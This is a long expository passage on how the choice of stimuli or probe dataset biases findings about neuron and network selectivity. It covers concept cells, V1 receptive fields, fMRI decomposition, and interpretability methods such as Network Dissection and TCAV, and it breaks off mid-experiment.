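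In these experiments, the investigators interviewed patients beforehand and chose pictures of celebrities, landmarks and family members the patients would recognize, rather than a random sample of what they knew. This makes sense when a patient is available for only a few days, because familiar pictures are more likely to produce responses. But the measured sparseness, meaning the probability that a cell responds to a given picture, may therefore be too high for everything else.

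Suppose a person knows 20,000 concepts, of which 500 are very familiar, and a cell responds to 0.54% of the familiar ones but only 0.054% of the rest. An investigator who tests only familiar pictures and applies the 0.54% to all 20,000 concepts would conclude that the cell responds to 108 of them. The true number would be about 13 (0.0054 × 500 + 0.00054 × 19,500). The tenfold difference is hypothetical, but Waydo and colleagues gave the bias from testing familiar pictures as one reason to treat their estimate as an upper limit.

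They also considered that the cells might signal that something is familiar or recent, rather than what it is. The brain might track only a few hundred such things at a time, in which case a sparseness of 0.54% would mean that each cell responds to just one or a few of them.

The category of stimuli matters too. Magyar and Collins suggest that if investigators played tunes instead of showing famous people, some of the nearly silent cells might respond often and some of the most responsive cells might fall silent. The two groups in their model might then be the same kind of cell, divided only by whether the experiment happened to include subjects they respond to.

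The same uncertainty affects current work. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients with epilepsy. They showed each patient 100 to 150 pictures, then built a short story around up to 12 of those that had produced responses. The patients learned the story in the evening, and recording continued overnight.

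Of the 339 units that responded to at least one picture, 314 responded to exactly one. Only 86 also responded to the written name of what the picture showed, and Niediek and colleagues called only these "concept cells". A response to a name is useful evidence because the written words "Jennifer Aniston" look nothing like her face. But it does not show that the cell would ignore everyone else, and the story and the tests around it used very few concepts.

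Niediek and colleagues note that any of the 1,076 unresponsive units might also have qualified as a concept cell if the right concept had been shown. These units outnumbered the confirmed concept cells by more than 12 to 1. This hardly weakens the study's main result, that cells for concepts in the story tended to fire together during deep sleep, because the unresponsive units were still a fair comparison for cells connected with the story. It matters more for claims about concept cells as a type. For example, 72% of the concept cells in the hippocampus fired less during REM sleep than when the patient was awake, a drop that was less common among unresponsive units. If many of those units were concept cells too, the difference might have more to do with which concepts the patient had just seen than with the type of cell.

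### Does the cell respond to a person or to a face?

Investigators may know which pictures a cell responds to and still be wrong about what those pictures have in common. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala* that some cells that seem to connect several people are responding to similar faces. In their main experiment, 12 patients saw 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, ten of each. Of the 1,577 neurons active enough to analyse, 155 responded selectively to certain people, 53 of them to one celebrity and 102 to several.

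To compare the celebrities' appearance, Cao and colleagues ran each photograph through an artificial network trained to recognize faces. They reduced the network's activations for each photograph to a point on a two-dimensional map, where similar faces lie close together. They then marked the regions of the map where each neuron responded more strongly than chance would explain. For 42 of the 102 neurons, which they call "feature neurons", all the celebrities that the neuron preferred fell within one region.

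A list of names cannot show whether a neuron responds to people's appearance or to the association between them. If a neuron responds to two actors who have similar faces and have worked together, an investigator who knows only who they are will probably report that it links two colleagues. Celebrities who are closely connected also tend to be seen as looking alike. When five patients rated pairs of celebrities on connection and resemblance, the two ratings had an average correlation of 0.40. Among 40 other people, the average was 0.52.

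Cao and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by sorting 62 of the neurons that preferred several people. Visual similarity alone explained 16, association alone explained 6, both explained 21 and neither explained 19. They also measured how often celebrities' names appeared together on the internet. By this measure, the people a feature neuron preferred were no more closely associated than other pairs. But the same was true of the other neurons that preferred several people, so the measure may have been too crude to detect the associations that matter to a patient.

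The experiments with new faces, including strangers and computer-generated faces, provide better evidence. A neuron's responses to celebrities in one region of the map predicted its responses to new faces in that region. These responses are hard to explain by association, because a patient has no shared history with a stranger.

Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala*, found 89 feature neurons among 874 recorded while patients looked at pictures of objects. One photograph was labeled "apple" but showed an indoor scene, and the network placed it near photographs of chairs. A neuron that responded to chairs also responded to this picture. In an analysis based only on the labels, that response would have looked like an exception.

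Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) dispute this account in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*. They object that the face experiment showed each photograph only once and used a weak threshold of two standard deviations, so many of the responses could be false positives. They also consider the regions on the map arbitrary, with weak responses inside them and strong ones outside. Their example is a neuron that responded to photographs of the actor Mr. T and to his written name. It also responded to Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three appeared in *Rocky* films. They attribute this to an association the patient had learned.

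The worry about false positives is reasonable. Cao and colleagues first selected neurons whose responses differed between celebrities, using a test that 5% of neurons would pass by chance. That would be about 79 of the 1,577 neurons, and they reported 155, although their second criterion would have removed some of those 79. But each celebrity appeared in ten different photographs, so the evidence for a preferred person came from more than one trial. False positives also would not explain why the regions predicted responses to new faces.

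Arruda and Quian Quiroga also argue that the responses came too late to be part of visual perception, and cite a delay of 438 milliseconds. That figure is for neurons that responded to a single person. Cao and colleagues report 264 milliseconds for the feature neurons and 387 for neurons that responded to associated people. This order fits their theory that the brain processes a face's appearance before it identifies the person. But 264 milliseconds is not much earlier than the 300 to 400 that Niediek and colleagues give as typical for concept cells, so timing alone can't settle the dispute.

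The Mr. T neuron is good evidence that some cells respond to more than appearance, but it can't show that all cells do. The results of Cao and colleagues suggest that both kinds may exist. A more direct test would record the same neuron's responses to the written names of the people it responds to most strongly, and to photographs of strangers who look like them. A neuron that stands for a person should respond to the name but not to the strangers, and a feature neuron should do the opposite.

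### A transistor for Donkey Kong

Investigators can also remove part of a system and see what stops working, which can mislead in a similar way to watching responses, even though it seems more conclusive. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that engineers understand completely. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the processor's behaviours.

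Jonas and Kording disabled a processor's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Some transistors made no difference, some were necessary for all three games, and some were necessary for only one. No part of the processor is dedicated to any game. Its transistors carry out simple steps, such as part of an addition, that any program can use. In a brain, the same result could naturally have been reported as the discovery of a *Donkey Kong* cell. But a transistor looked specific to *Donkey Kong* only because the other two games could start without it, and a fourth game might have needed it too.

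## Do natural scenes give a truer picture than designed stimuli?

Experimenters choose bars, gratings and corner patterns by guessing what a cell might respond to. They can use natural scenes, meaning photographs or films of the ordinary world, without making that guess. A few thousand photographs contain fur, foliage, shadows and faces in combinations no experimenter planned, and they look more like what an animal sees every day than designed stimuli do.

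*Natural Stimulus Statistics Alter the Receptive Field Structure of V1 Neurons* (Stephen David, William Vinje and Jack Gallant, 2004) compared two models of each V1 neuron, one fitted to its responses to gratings and the other to its responses to natural stimuli. The models fitted to natural stimuli were, on average, more than twice as accurate at predicting responses to new natural stimuli.

The test favoured those models because it used the kind of stimulus they were fitted to. Models fitted to gratings might have done better on a test with gratings. But a complete description of a neuron would predict its response to any stimulus, so the descriptions obtained from gratings were incomplete. Gratings may never have triggered some of the neurons' behaviour. Or the models may have been too simple for either kind of stimulus, so that each fit was an approximation that worked only for stimuli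 like those used to produce it.

### The dispute of 2005

In December 2005, *Nature Neuroscience* published two articles with opposing views on this question. In *A natural approach to studying vision*, Felsen and Dan (2005) argued that natural stimuli are vital for understanding how the brain processes what an animal encounters, and that researchers would need to know both the properties of natural scenes and how neurons respond to them. Most ideas about vision had come from experiments with simple stimuli varied along a few dimensions. Felsen and Dan focused on the early visual pathway, where that approach had been used longest.

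*In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) recommends building models of vision with designed stimuli and testing them with natural images. It accepts that a finished model must predict responses to natural scenes, but calls the use of natural images to explore how neurons work "so fraught with difficulty that it is not useful".

One reason was that the properties of a natural image tend to occur together. An edge usually continues beyond the receptive field, and it often separates two surfaces that also differ in texture and brightness. If a cell responds, any of these properties might be the cause. This is the same confounding problem on a much larger scale, because nobody has a full list of which properties occur together in photographs.

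Rust and Movshon also argued that models predicted responses to natural scenes poorly because they left out known mechanisms. For example, V1 cells adjust their sensitivity according to the light level and respond less after long exposure to high contrast. Researchers had discovered all of these mechanisms with synthetic stimuli.

Rust and Movshon added that nobody had found a V1 response to natural stimuli that a model with all these mechanisms could not explain. This was weaker support than it sounds because, as they acknowledged, nobody could yet fit the full model to an individual cell to test it.

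Suppose someone did fit the full model, and it failed on a film of a forest. The experimenter would know that a mechanism was missing but not which one. Rust and Movshon argued that the experimenter would have to return to stimuli that test one hypothesis at a time to find out.

They made an exception for exploring higher visual areas, where cells have complex properties and unknown circuitry. They thought natural stimuli might be the best or only way to begin there, but considered V1 well past that stage. Tang and colleagues later found many V1 cells that prefer complex patterns, which suggests that V1 still needed some exploring, although those patterns were designed.

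### How correlated pixels mislead

The correlation problem is easiest to see in the most common method for finding a cell's filter. An experimenter shows the cell random images, keeps those that came just before an impulse, or "spike", and averages them. If light on one pixel excites the cell, that pixel is bright in this spike-triggered average. Pixels that don't affect the cell average out to grey. When the images are white noise, in which every pixel varies independently, the average has the same shape as the filter.

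In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. Suppose two pixels, A and B, each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. A cell that responds only to A has true weights of 1 for A and 0 for B. But when A is bright enough to excite the cell, B is usually bright too, so the spike-triggered average is proportional to 1 for A and 0.8 for B, and the cell seems to respond to both.

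For a linear cell, there is an exact correction. Let *s* be the list of pixel brightnesses in an image, measured from their averages, *w* the cell's weights and *r* its response. The average of *r* × *s* over all images equals *Cw*, where *C* is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. Multiplying by the inverse of that matrix recovers the weights:

*w* = *C*⁻¹ × average of (*r* × *s*)

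In the example, this turns 1 and 0.8 back into 1 and 0, but it also amplifies noise. If the experimenter measures 0.7 for B instead of 0.8, the corrected weights are 1.22 and −0.28, so a measurement error of 0.1 produces an error of more than 0.2 in each weight. If the correlation between the pixels were 0.95, the same measurement error would give weights of about 2 and −1.

David and Gallant (2005), in *Predicting neuronal responses during natural vision*, therefore used an approximate inverse, which sets a weight to zero wherever the stimulus varies too little to estimate it reliably. Natural images have much less fine detail than coarse structure, so the weights for fine detail are hard to estimate with this method. Partly for this reason, David and Gallant also reduced each frame to 18 by 18 pixels.

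More data would reduce the noise, but no amount of data would make the method work for every nonlinear cell. Suppose a stimulus set has three images, shown equally often. Brightness is again measured relative to the average, and both cells below ignore pixel B.

| Image | Pixel A | Pixel B | Response of a linear cell | Response of a cell with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
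| 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The two pixels are uncorrelated, since 2 × 1 + 0 × (−2) + (−2) × 1 = 0. For the linear cell, multiplying each response by the pixel's brightness and adding up the results gives 8 for A and 0 for B, which is right. For the cell with a threshold, the totals are 4 for A and 2 for B. The correction can't remove B's total because there is no correlation to correct for, so it only divides each total by the pixel's own sum of squares. This gives 4/8 = 0.5 for A and 2/6 = 0.33 for B, so B appears to excite the cell two-thirds as strongly as A.

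The error arises because B is bright whenever A is far from its average in either direction. A covariance misses this relationship because it captures only linear ones, and the omission causes an error when a cell responds at only one end of A's range. Pixels in Gaussian noise have only linear relationships, so the correction works there even for a cell with a threshold, but pixels in photographs also have many nonlinear ones.

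In *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, Sharpee, Rust and Bialek measured the effect on a simulated simple cell whose filter they knew. They gave it patches of photographs and computed the spike-triggered average without noise, as if they had infinite data. After the correction, the overlap between the estimated filter and the true one was 0.14, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. For a complex cell, the spike-triggered average is zero, because the cell responds equally to a pattern and its negative, so the two cancel.

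Their alternative was to look for the filter whose output reveals most about whether the cell will fire. For a candidate filter *v* with output *x*, this information is

*I*(*v*) = Σ P(*x* | spike) × log₂[P(*x* | spike) / P(*x*)]

where the sum runs over all values of *x*. If the output is distributed the same way before spikes as at other times, every ratio is 1 and the information is zero. An algorithm adjusts *v* until *I* stops rising. This brought the overlap up to 0.92, and it makes no assumption about how pixels are related. It does assume that the cell depends on only a few filters, and it needs a lot of data. The simulation used about 50,000 spikes at an average of 0.05 per frame, which is a million frames. David and Gallant had 11,000 samples for one of their real cells.

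Sharpee and colleagues also simulated an auditory neuron and played it English and Russian prose. The two languages produced different spike-triggered averages, and neither average matched the neuron's filter. An investigator relying on those averages might have reported that the neuron changes with the language. The filters that maximized information were almost identical for both languages.

### Is the stimulus at fault, or the model?

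David and Gallant's recordings show how much the results depend on the model. They played natural films to two awake macaques and fitted two models to each of 72 V1 neurons. One was a linear filter on the image. The other, which suits complex cells, first discarded the positions of light and dark stripes and kept only their strength, spacing and orientation.

For one neuron, the linear filter showed no clear orientation preference and explained 3% of the variance in the responses to new film. The other model, fitted to the same data, showed a clear preference for vertical and explained 37%. Someone who used natural films with only the linear model would have missed the orientation preference, which Hubel and Wiesel found with the edge of a glass slide. Across the neurons with enough data, the linear model explained 21% of the explainable variance (the part that isn't noise), and the other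 model explained 40%.

This supports Rust and Movshon's claim that the models were too simple, and so does a later result from the LGN. According to Medical Xpress (2008), Valerio Mante and colleagues used gratings of different brightness and contrast to build a model that predicted neurons' responses to an entirely different class of stimuli. The neuroscientist Garrett Stanley described it as a bridge between the "two stimulus worlds". But even a linear model had done fairly well in the LGN, which is much easier to model than V1.

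Some differences in how V1 responds to the two kinds of stimulus are harder to explain away. In *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005) recorded from cats and first identified the visual features each complex cell preferred. For each photograph, they then made a random pattern that had the same overall contrast and contained the preferred feature at the same strength, but had no other structure. In the standard model, a complex cell's response depends only on its preferred features, so the cell should respond equally to both.

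As a feature became stronger, the responses of the 14 complex cells rose more steeply in photographs than in the random patterns. The 14 simple cells showed no such difference. The effect depended on how the stripes that make up an image line up, which creates sharp edges, and not on the balance of coarse and fine detail. Methods based on natural images might have distorted the features, so the team repeated the test on ten more complex cells, using features estimated with gratings, and found the same effect.

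The samples were small, the cats were anaesthetized, and a model that included more of the known effects of context might also have predicted the result. Even so, an experimenter who used only random patterns would have underestimated how sensitive these cells are, though the random patterns were still needed for comparison with the photographs.

*How stimulus statistics affect the receptive fields of cells* (Almasi, Meffin and colleagues, 2020) compared natural scenes with white noise in cat V1, again with equal overall contrast. Natural scenes revealed around twice as many filters, probably because some features reach much higher contrast in natural scenes than in noise, so noise hardly tests whether a cell responds to them.

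Natural films can also include a designed comparison. Haslinger, Pipa and colleagues (2012), in *Context Matters*, showed macaques a film, then the same film with everything outside the recorded cells' receptive fields masked. The typical neuron's firing rate differed significantly between the two versions during 23% of the film, even though the image inside its receptive field was the same. The film provided realistic surroundings, and the mask isolated their effect.

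### Images made for one neuron

More recent experiments combine the two approaches. Researchers record a neuron's responses to thousands of natural images and train an artificial network to predict those responses. They then use the network to design a new stimulus for that neuron and show it to the animal.

The design step relies on being able to calculate how every pixel affects the network's prediction. Starting from noise, the computer changes each pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the predicted response, and repeats this many times:

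new image = old image + step size × gradient of the predicted response

The gradient is the list of these pixel effects. After enough steps along the gradient, the result is the image that the network predicts will excite the neuron most. Researchers limit the image's overall contrast, since otherwise the computer could raise the response just by increasing the contrast.

This answers much of Rust and Movshon's objection. A network can learn many kinds of nonlinear response without anyone specifying them first. Synthesizing images also provides a check that training on photographs alone can't. If the network has learned a feature that only accompanies the one driving the neuron, the synthesized image will contain the wrong feature and the real neuron will probably respond weakly.

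Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) used such a loop in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* to study invariance, meaning how much an image can change without weakening a neuron's response. On the first day, they showed mice 5,100 photographs while imaging thousands of V1 neurons. They trained the networks overnight and tested the synthesized images on the same neurons the next day. The median correlation between predicted and actual responses to new photographs was 0.71 across 33,714 neurons, after correction for noise.

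For each neuron, they synthesized 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible but still produced at least 85% of the maximum response in the network. They first tested the method on simulated cells. All 20 images for simple cells were nearly the same striped patch, while for complex cells the stripes shifted position from image to image, as they should.

Many of the real neurons showed an arrangement that nobody had described before. One part of the receptive field required a fixed pattern, while the other responded well to any piece of a particular texture, usually finer than the pattern. Ding and colleagues suggest that such neurons help detect the boundaries of objects. An experimenter using gratings would have had to suspect this arrangement already in order to find it.

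When the team showed the images to the mice, the sets for 500 neurons produced on average 75% of the response to the most exciting input, below the 85% required in the network. The network therefore somewhat overestimated the responses, but control images that differed from the most exciting input by the same amount in other ways produced much weaker responses. The researchers chose these 500 from neurons whose images varied a lot, so the test is weaker evidence about the other neurons.

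They also used the network to search more than 41 million pieces of photographs for ones that would excite a neuron as strongly as the synthesized images. Only 0.006% did. At that rate, a set of 5,100 photographs would contain 0.3 such images for a typical neuron, so the best photograph from the first day would usually have fallen well short. The network had to infer the neuron's preferred image from weaker responses, which is why the second day of recording matters so much.

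Searching only for stimuli that excite a neuron also limits what can be found. Many neurons fire steadily even when an animal looks at a grey screen, so a stimulus can also lower their activity. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) synthesized both the most and the least exciting inputs for neurons in macaque V1 and in V4, an intermediate visual area. They did this by changing the stimulus step by step to raise or lower the neuron's predicted response.

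In many neurons that respond to a wide range of images, one feature increased activity and a second reduced it. Natural images also fell along a continuum between the two features, and responses rose roughly in line with how close an image was to the exciting one. A description based only on the most exciting input would miss the feature that reduces activity. Karantzas and colleagues gave all the images for a neuron the same overall contrast, but note that this may not fully rule out contrast as an explanation for the weakest responses.

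Their study also had to leave out neurons whose responses the networks predicted badly, keeping 443 of 453 neurons in V1 but only 205 of 394 in V4. The excluded V4 neurons may well be the ones with the most unfamiliar preferences. This reporting bias resembles the one in earlier electrode studies, except that a neuron has to be predictable rather than active to be included.

Rust and Movshon accepted natural stimuli for areas like V4. In *A large calcium-imaging dataset reveals a systematic V4 organization for natural scenes*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023) showed three monkeys 17,000 to 20,000 photographs each and recorded the activity of small patches of cortex. They trained a network on the results and used it to rank another 50,000 photographs for each patch. Neighbouring patches formed clusters that responded most strongly to particular colours, textures, edges, round objects or faces.

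To check this, they showed two of the monkeys 16 photographs for each predicted cluster. In one monkey 77.9% of the patches responded most strongly to the group the network had predicted, and in the other 87.3% did. This confirms the ranking of the groups, but not that a patch's preferred group contains the best possible stimulus for it. Synthesized images have the same limitation to some extent, because the computer finds them by searching the predictions of a network that has learned only from photographs. If a neuron responds to something that still photographs never show, such as a direction of movement, optimizing images on that network will not reveal it.

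### Food and music

Researchers who study the human brain usually can't record single neurons. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in voxels, small cubes of tissue that each contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. Researchers have used it to find regions that respond selectively to faces, places, bodies and words. Nancy Kanwisher, who discovered the face-selective regions, told MIT that researchers found most of these regions by specifically looking for them, and that there could be others nobody had thought to look for.

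Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022), in *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, tried to avoid choosing the categories in advance. They took fMRI responses to thousands of photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset and broke them down into a few components, without using any labels for the photographs. Each component has a non-negative response to every photograph and a non-negative weight in every voxel. The components are fitted so that multiplying each one's responses by its weights and adding the results reproduces the original measurements as closely as possible.

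The breakdown can reveal groups of neurons that are hard to see in any one voxel. Suppose one group responds at 10 to food and 0 to chairs, and another at 2 to food and 8 to chairs. A voxel with 20% of its neurons in the food group would respond at 3.6 to food and 6.4 to chairs, so it would seem to prefer chairs. A voxel with 40% would respond at 5.2 and 4.8, so it would seem to have no preference. Because the proportions vary from voxel to voxel, the method can estimate the two groups' separate responses if it has enough voxels and photographs.

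One component appeared consistently across participants, and its response to a photograph correlated strongly with how prominent food was in the picture (Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher, 2024, *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex*). Pennock and colleagues also reported food-selective areas, as did Jain, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*. All three teams used the same dataset, so their findings are not independent. Jain and colleagues also tested additional image sets and ran a new fMRI experiment with greyscale pictures of food. Removing colour matters because food in photographs is often brightly coloured, so a region that prefers colour could appear to prefer food.

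Some earlier studies did include food, so its absence from stimulus lists doesn't fully explain why it was missed. In *Domain Specificity in Visual Cortex* (2006), Paul Downing, Kanwisher and colleagues surveyed responses to a fixed list of categories that included fruits and vegetables, and found no strongly selective regions beyond the kinds already known. But according to *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex*, a 2024 study, other researchers had already found responses to food by comparing it with other categories, the same method that had identified the regions for faces.

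Other explanations fit better. Jain and colleagues point out that foods look very different from one another, which may make selectivity for them harder to detect. They also credit the greater sensitivity of newer experiments. Fruits and vegetables are also a narrow sample of food. A summary by the US research funder NSF suggests that the food-selective neurons share voxels with other neurons, in which case comparing whole voxels could miss them even if food was one of the categories tested. Nobody has shown how much each of these factors contributed. The decomposition added evidence of how prominent food selectivity is, more than the idea that it exists. Testing one category at a time can't provide that evidence.

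The method doesn't supply the name "food" either. Researchers look at the photographs with the highest responses and decide what they have in common. *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* supports a different description, that the response is to objects people pick up and use, including food. Pictures of soup and other foods that nobody picks up by hand, along with pictures of tools, would help distinguish the two descriptions.

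The same laboratory had earlier used decomposition on the auditory cortex. In *Distinct Cortical Pathways for Music and Speech Revealed by Hypothesis-Free Voxel Decomposition*, Sam Norman-Haignere, Kanwisher and Josh McDermott (2015) recorded fMRI responses to a broad collection of everyday sounds and found one component selective for music and another for speech. The preference for music was weak in individual voxels and became clear only after the decomposition, so the right stimuli alone would not have been enough to reveal it.

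### What photographs leave out

Photographs are also a selective set of stimuli, because people photograph what interests them, usually from human height and with the subject near the middle. Ding and colleagues took their 5,100 images from ImageNet, a collection that computer scientists assembled to train networks to recognize objects. The images show real scenes, but they look little like what a mouse sees from the floor.

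Studies can fail to report a selective response even to things that are in the photographs. The dataset behind the food findings includes labelled tools, such as scissors and kitchen utensils, yet none of the three teams reported a response selective for tools. One team suggested this was because it had focused on the underside of the visual cortex, while the clearest responses to tools are often on the side.

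Rare combinations are a more general problem. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* (Martinez-Garcia, Bertalmío and Malo, 2019) examines a standard model of the visual cortex fitted to a large database of distorted photographs, in which people had rated how visible the distortions were. The model predicted the ratings well but failed to reproduce masking, a basic effect in which a striped pattern is harder to see against similar stripes than against different ones.

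The database had no systematic examples of this masking effect, so the fitting process did nothing to make the model reproduce it. Martinez-Garcia and colleagues used simple striped patterns to find the fault and to adjust an extended version of the model. The new version reproduced the effect and still predicted the ratings about as well as other models, so the photographs alone would have given them little reason to prefer it.

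## How far do labelled-concept methods depend on the probe dataset?

Researchers can show an artificial network millions of photographs, far more than an animal or a patient could view. But to report that part of a network represents "sofa", most methods need images in which people have already marked the sofas, and only a few large collections have such labels.

### Network Dissection, linear probes and TCAV

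Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the method that Räz criticized for choosing from a fixed list of concepts. It labels single units in networks that process images. Such a unit computes an activation at many positions in an image, so investigators get a rough map of where it is active. They make this map for every image in the probe dataset and keep only the areas where the activation exceeds a high threshold. For each concept in the label set, they compare these active areas with the areas that people have labelled. The score is the intersection over union:

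IoU = (area both active and labelled) / (area active, labelled or both)

Suppose a unit's active areas add up to 10,000 pixels over the whole dataset, horses cover 20,000 pixels, and 5,000 pixels belong to both. The score for "horse" is then 5,000 / 25,000 = 0.2. The unit receives the label with the highest score, provided it exceeds 0.04, the cut-off that Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) give in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. This cut-off is lenient. If the active and labelled areas are equally large, they need to share only about 8% of their area to score 0.04, so more than nine-tenths of the unit's active area may lie outside the concept.

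Broden, the most common probe dataset for this method, combines four image collections and has labels for about 1,200 concepts. A unit that detects anything else receives the closest of these labels, or none.

A linear probe reads a concept from a whole layer instead of a single unit. Investigators collect the layer's activations for images with the concept and for images without it, then train a classifier that computes

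score = *v*₁*z*₁ + *v*₂*z*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*z*ₙ + *b*

Here *z*₁ to *z*ₙ are the activations and *v*₁ to *v*ₙ are weights. Training adjusts the weights and the constant *b* to make the score positive for images with the concept and negative for the rest, as far as possible. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on images they held back from training.

Each probe is trained to detect one labelled concept, and the training examples determine what that concept means in practice. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that probing can identify only concepts that people were already looking for and had defined well enough to collect good examples.

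The weights of a probe also form a direction in activation space. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, call this direction a concept activation vector. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), measures whether moving along it raises the network's score for a class, such as "zebra". For each zebra image, they calculate

*S* = *g*₁*v*₁ + *g*₂*v*₂ + … + *g*ₙ*v*ₙ

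where *g* is the gradient, which lists how much a small increase in each activation would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which *S* is positive.

Suppose a layer has two units, the gradient for one image is (2, −1), and the vector for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8). Then *S* = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and the image counts as evidence that stripes matter. If other photographs of striped things had produced the vector (0.28, 0.96), *S* would be 0.56 − 0.96 = −0.4, and the same image would count as evidence against it. The sign changes even though the two vectors point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles).

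TCAV has no fixed label set, so analysts can add any concept they can find examples of. Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 images from a search engine for some concepts. But a different set of images may produce a different vector. The method also needs a second set, usually random images, to represent the absence of the concept.

### One network, two sets of photographs

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much the choice of images matters by changing the probe dataset while keeping the network and the methods the same. The network sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The probe datasets were two parts of Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

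Network Dissection gave 123 of the 512 units in the network's penultimate layer a label from each dataset. The other 389 missed the cut-off on at least one dataset and dropped out of the comparison. Of the 123 units, 60 (49%) received very different labels according to the study's main text, or 69 (56%) according to its appendix.

The supplement to the conference version, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), gives the overlap of each disputed unit with both of its labels:

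| Unit | Label from ADE20k | Its overlap on ADE20k | Its overlap on Pascal | Label from Pascal | Its overlap on ADE20k | Its overlap on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | 0.000 | horse | 0.011 | 0.171 |
| 185 | chair | 0.077 | 0.011 | horse | 0.014 | 0.153 |
| 260 | flower | 0.082 | 0.064 | food | 0.033 | 0.069 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | 0.005 | bus | 0.000 | 0.279 |

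Unit 239 might respond to both pool tables and horses, in which case each dataset would have revealed only one of the two concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues rejected this explanation for most units, because only 7 of the 69, including unit 260, passed the cut-off for both labels on the same dataset.

But some of the low scores probably come from differences between the datasets' vocabularies. Nine of the disputed units have the Pascal label "bus", and all nine have an overlap of exactly zero with "bus" on ADE20k, where the label for buses is "autobus". Units with the Pascal labels "airplane", "potted plant" and "TV monitor" show the same pattern, and together these four labels account for 22 of the 69 units. These units' overlap with ADE20k's own name for the object can't be higher than their overlap with the label they received on ADE20k, but it might still be above 0.04. The check for multiple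 meanings is therefore inconclusive for about a third of the disputed units. Similarly, the zero for pool tables on Pascal may only mean that Pascal has few or no labelled pool tables.

Explanations of the network's decisions also changed with the probe dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a simple model to predict the network's choice of scene from the labelled objects in each image. With ADE20k, the most important objects for "hockey arena" were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard. With Pascal, they were a plaything and a road.

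An explanation limited to labelled concepts can seem sensible and still be wrong. Another method explained "bathroom" by the presence of a toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. All five objects were harder to detect from a network's activations than the bathroom was, so the network may not recognize bathrooms by first recognizing these objects. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the scene network was trained directly on the scene classes, while the objects were detected with only a linear classifier on another network's activations.

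For TCAV, the researchers trained one concept activation vector on each dataset for each of 32 common concepts. They measured each vector's quality by the probability that it ranks a random image with the concept above one without it, where guessing would give 50%. Average quality was high, at 92.0% on ADE20k and 88.1% on Pascal, but the mean cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was only 0.078 according to the text, or 0.087 according to the results table.

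Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about ±0.04, so most of these pairs were only slightly more alike than chance. The most similar pair was for "ceiling", with a cosine of 0.267. The two vectors for "sofa" ranked images correctly 95.9% and 91.2% of the time, but their cosine was −0.009.

### How can two accurate probes disagree?

A probe's weights depend on what it has to ignore as well as on what it has to detect. Suppose a layer has three units. The first responds to sofas, but also to light and to people. The others respond only to light and only to people:

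first unit = sofa + light + people

second unit = light / 3

third unit = people / 3

In one dataset, the light varies but no photograph contains people. A probe can isolate the sofa by subtracting three times the second unit from the first, which gives the weights (1, −3, 0). In another dataset, only some photographs contain people and the light stays at zero. The probe then subtracts three times the third unit instead, which gives the weights (1, 0, −3). Each probe is perfect on its own dataset, but the cosine between their weight vectors is 1/10.

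The network represents sofas identically in both cases. A probe trained on the combined datasets would learn (1, −3, −3), which works everywhere. So a low cosine between two accurate probes shows that at least one of the vectors is specific to its dataset, not that the concept is absent. TCAV would use either vector as *the* direction for "sofa".

Probes for the same concept can also differ because a layer often has many more activations than a probe has training images, so many directions separate those images equally well. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found that a linear classifier could separate the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts they tried, and that its direction depended on the training algorithm.

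A more worrying explanation is that each probe may detect something that usually appears with sofas, rather than sofas themselves, and that this differs between the two datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that Pascal's images of bedrooms tend to show a person or animal asleep on a bed, while those in ADE20k show the whole room. An accurate probe for "bed" could therefore rely partly on sleeping animals in Pascal and on bedroom furniture in ADE20k. Testing the probes on photographs of beds in unusual places would help to rule this out, but testing them on ordinary images from the same dataset would not.

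### What an accurate probe has learned

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well a probe performs when none of its training images contain the concept, such as a car. For each concept, they first trained an ordinary probe on 50 images that contained it and 50 that did not. They ran this probe on more images without the concept and collected 50 that it misclassified as containing the concept. They then trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from ordinary images without the concept.

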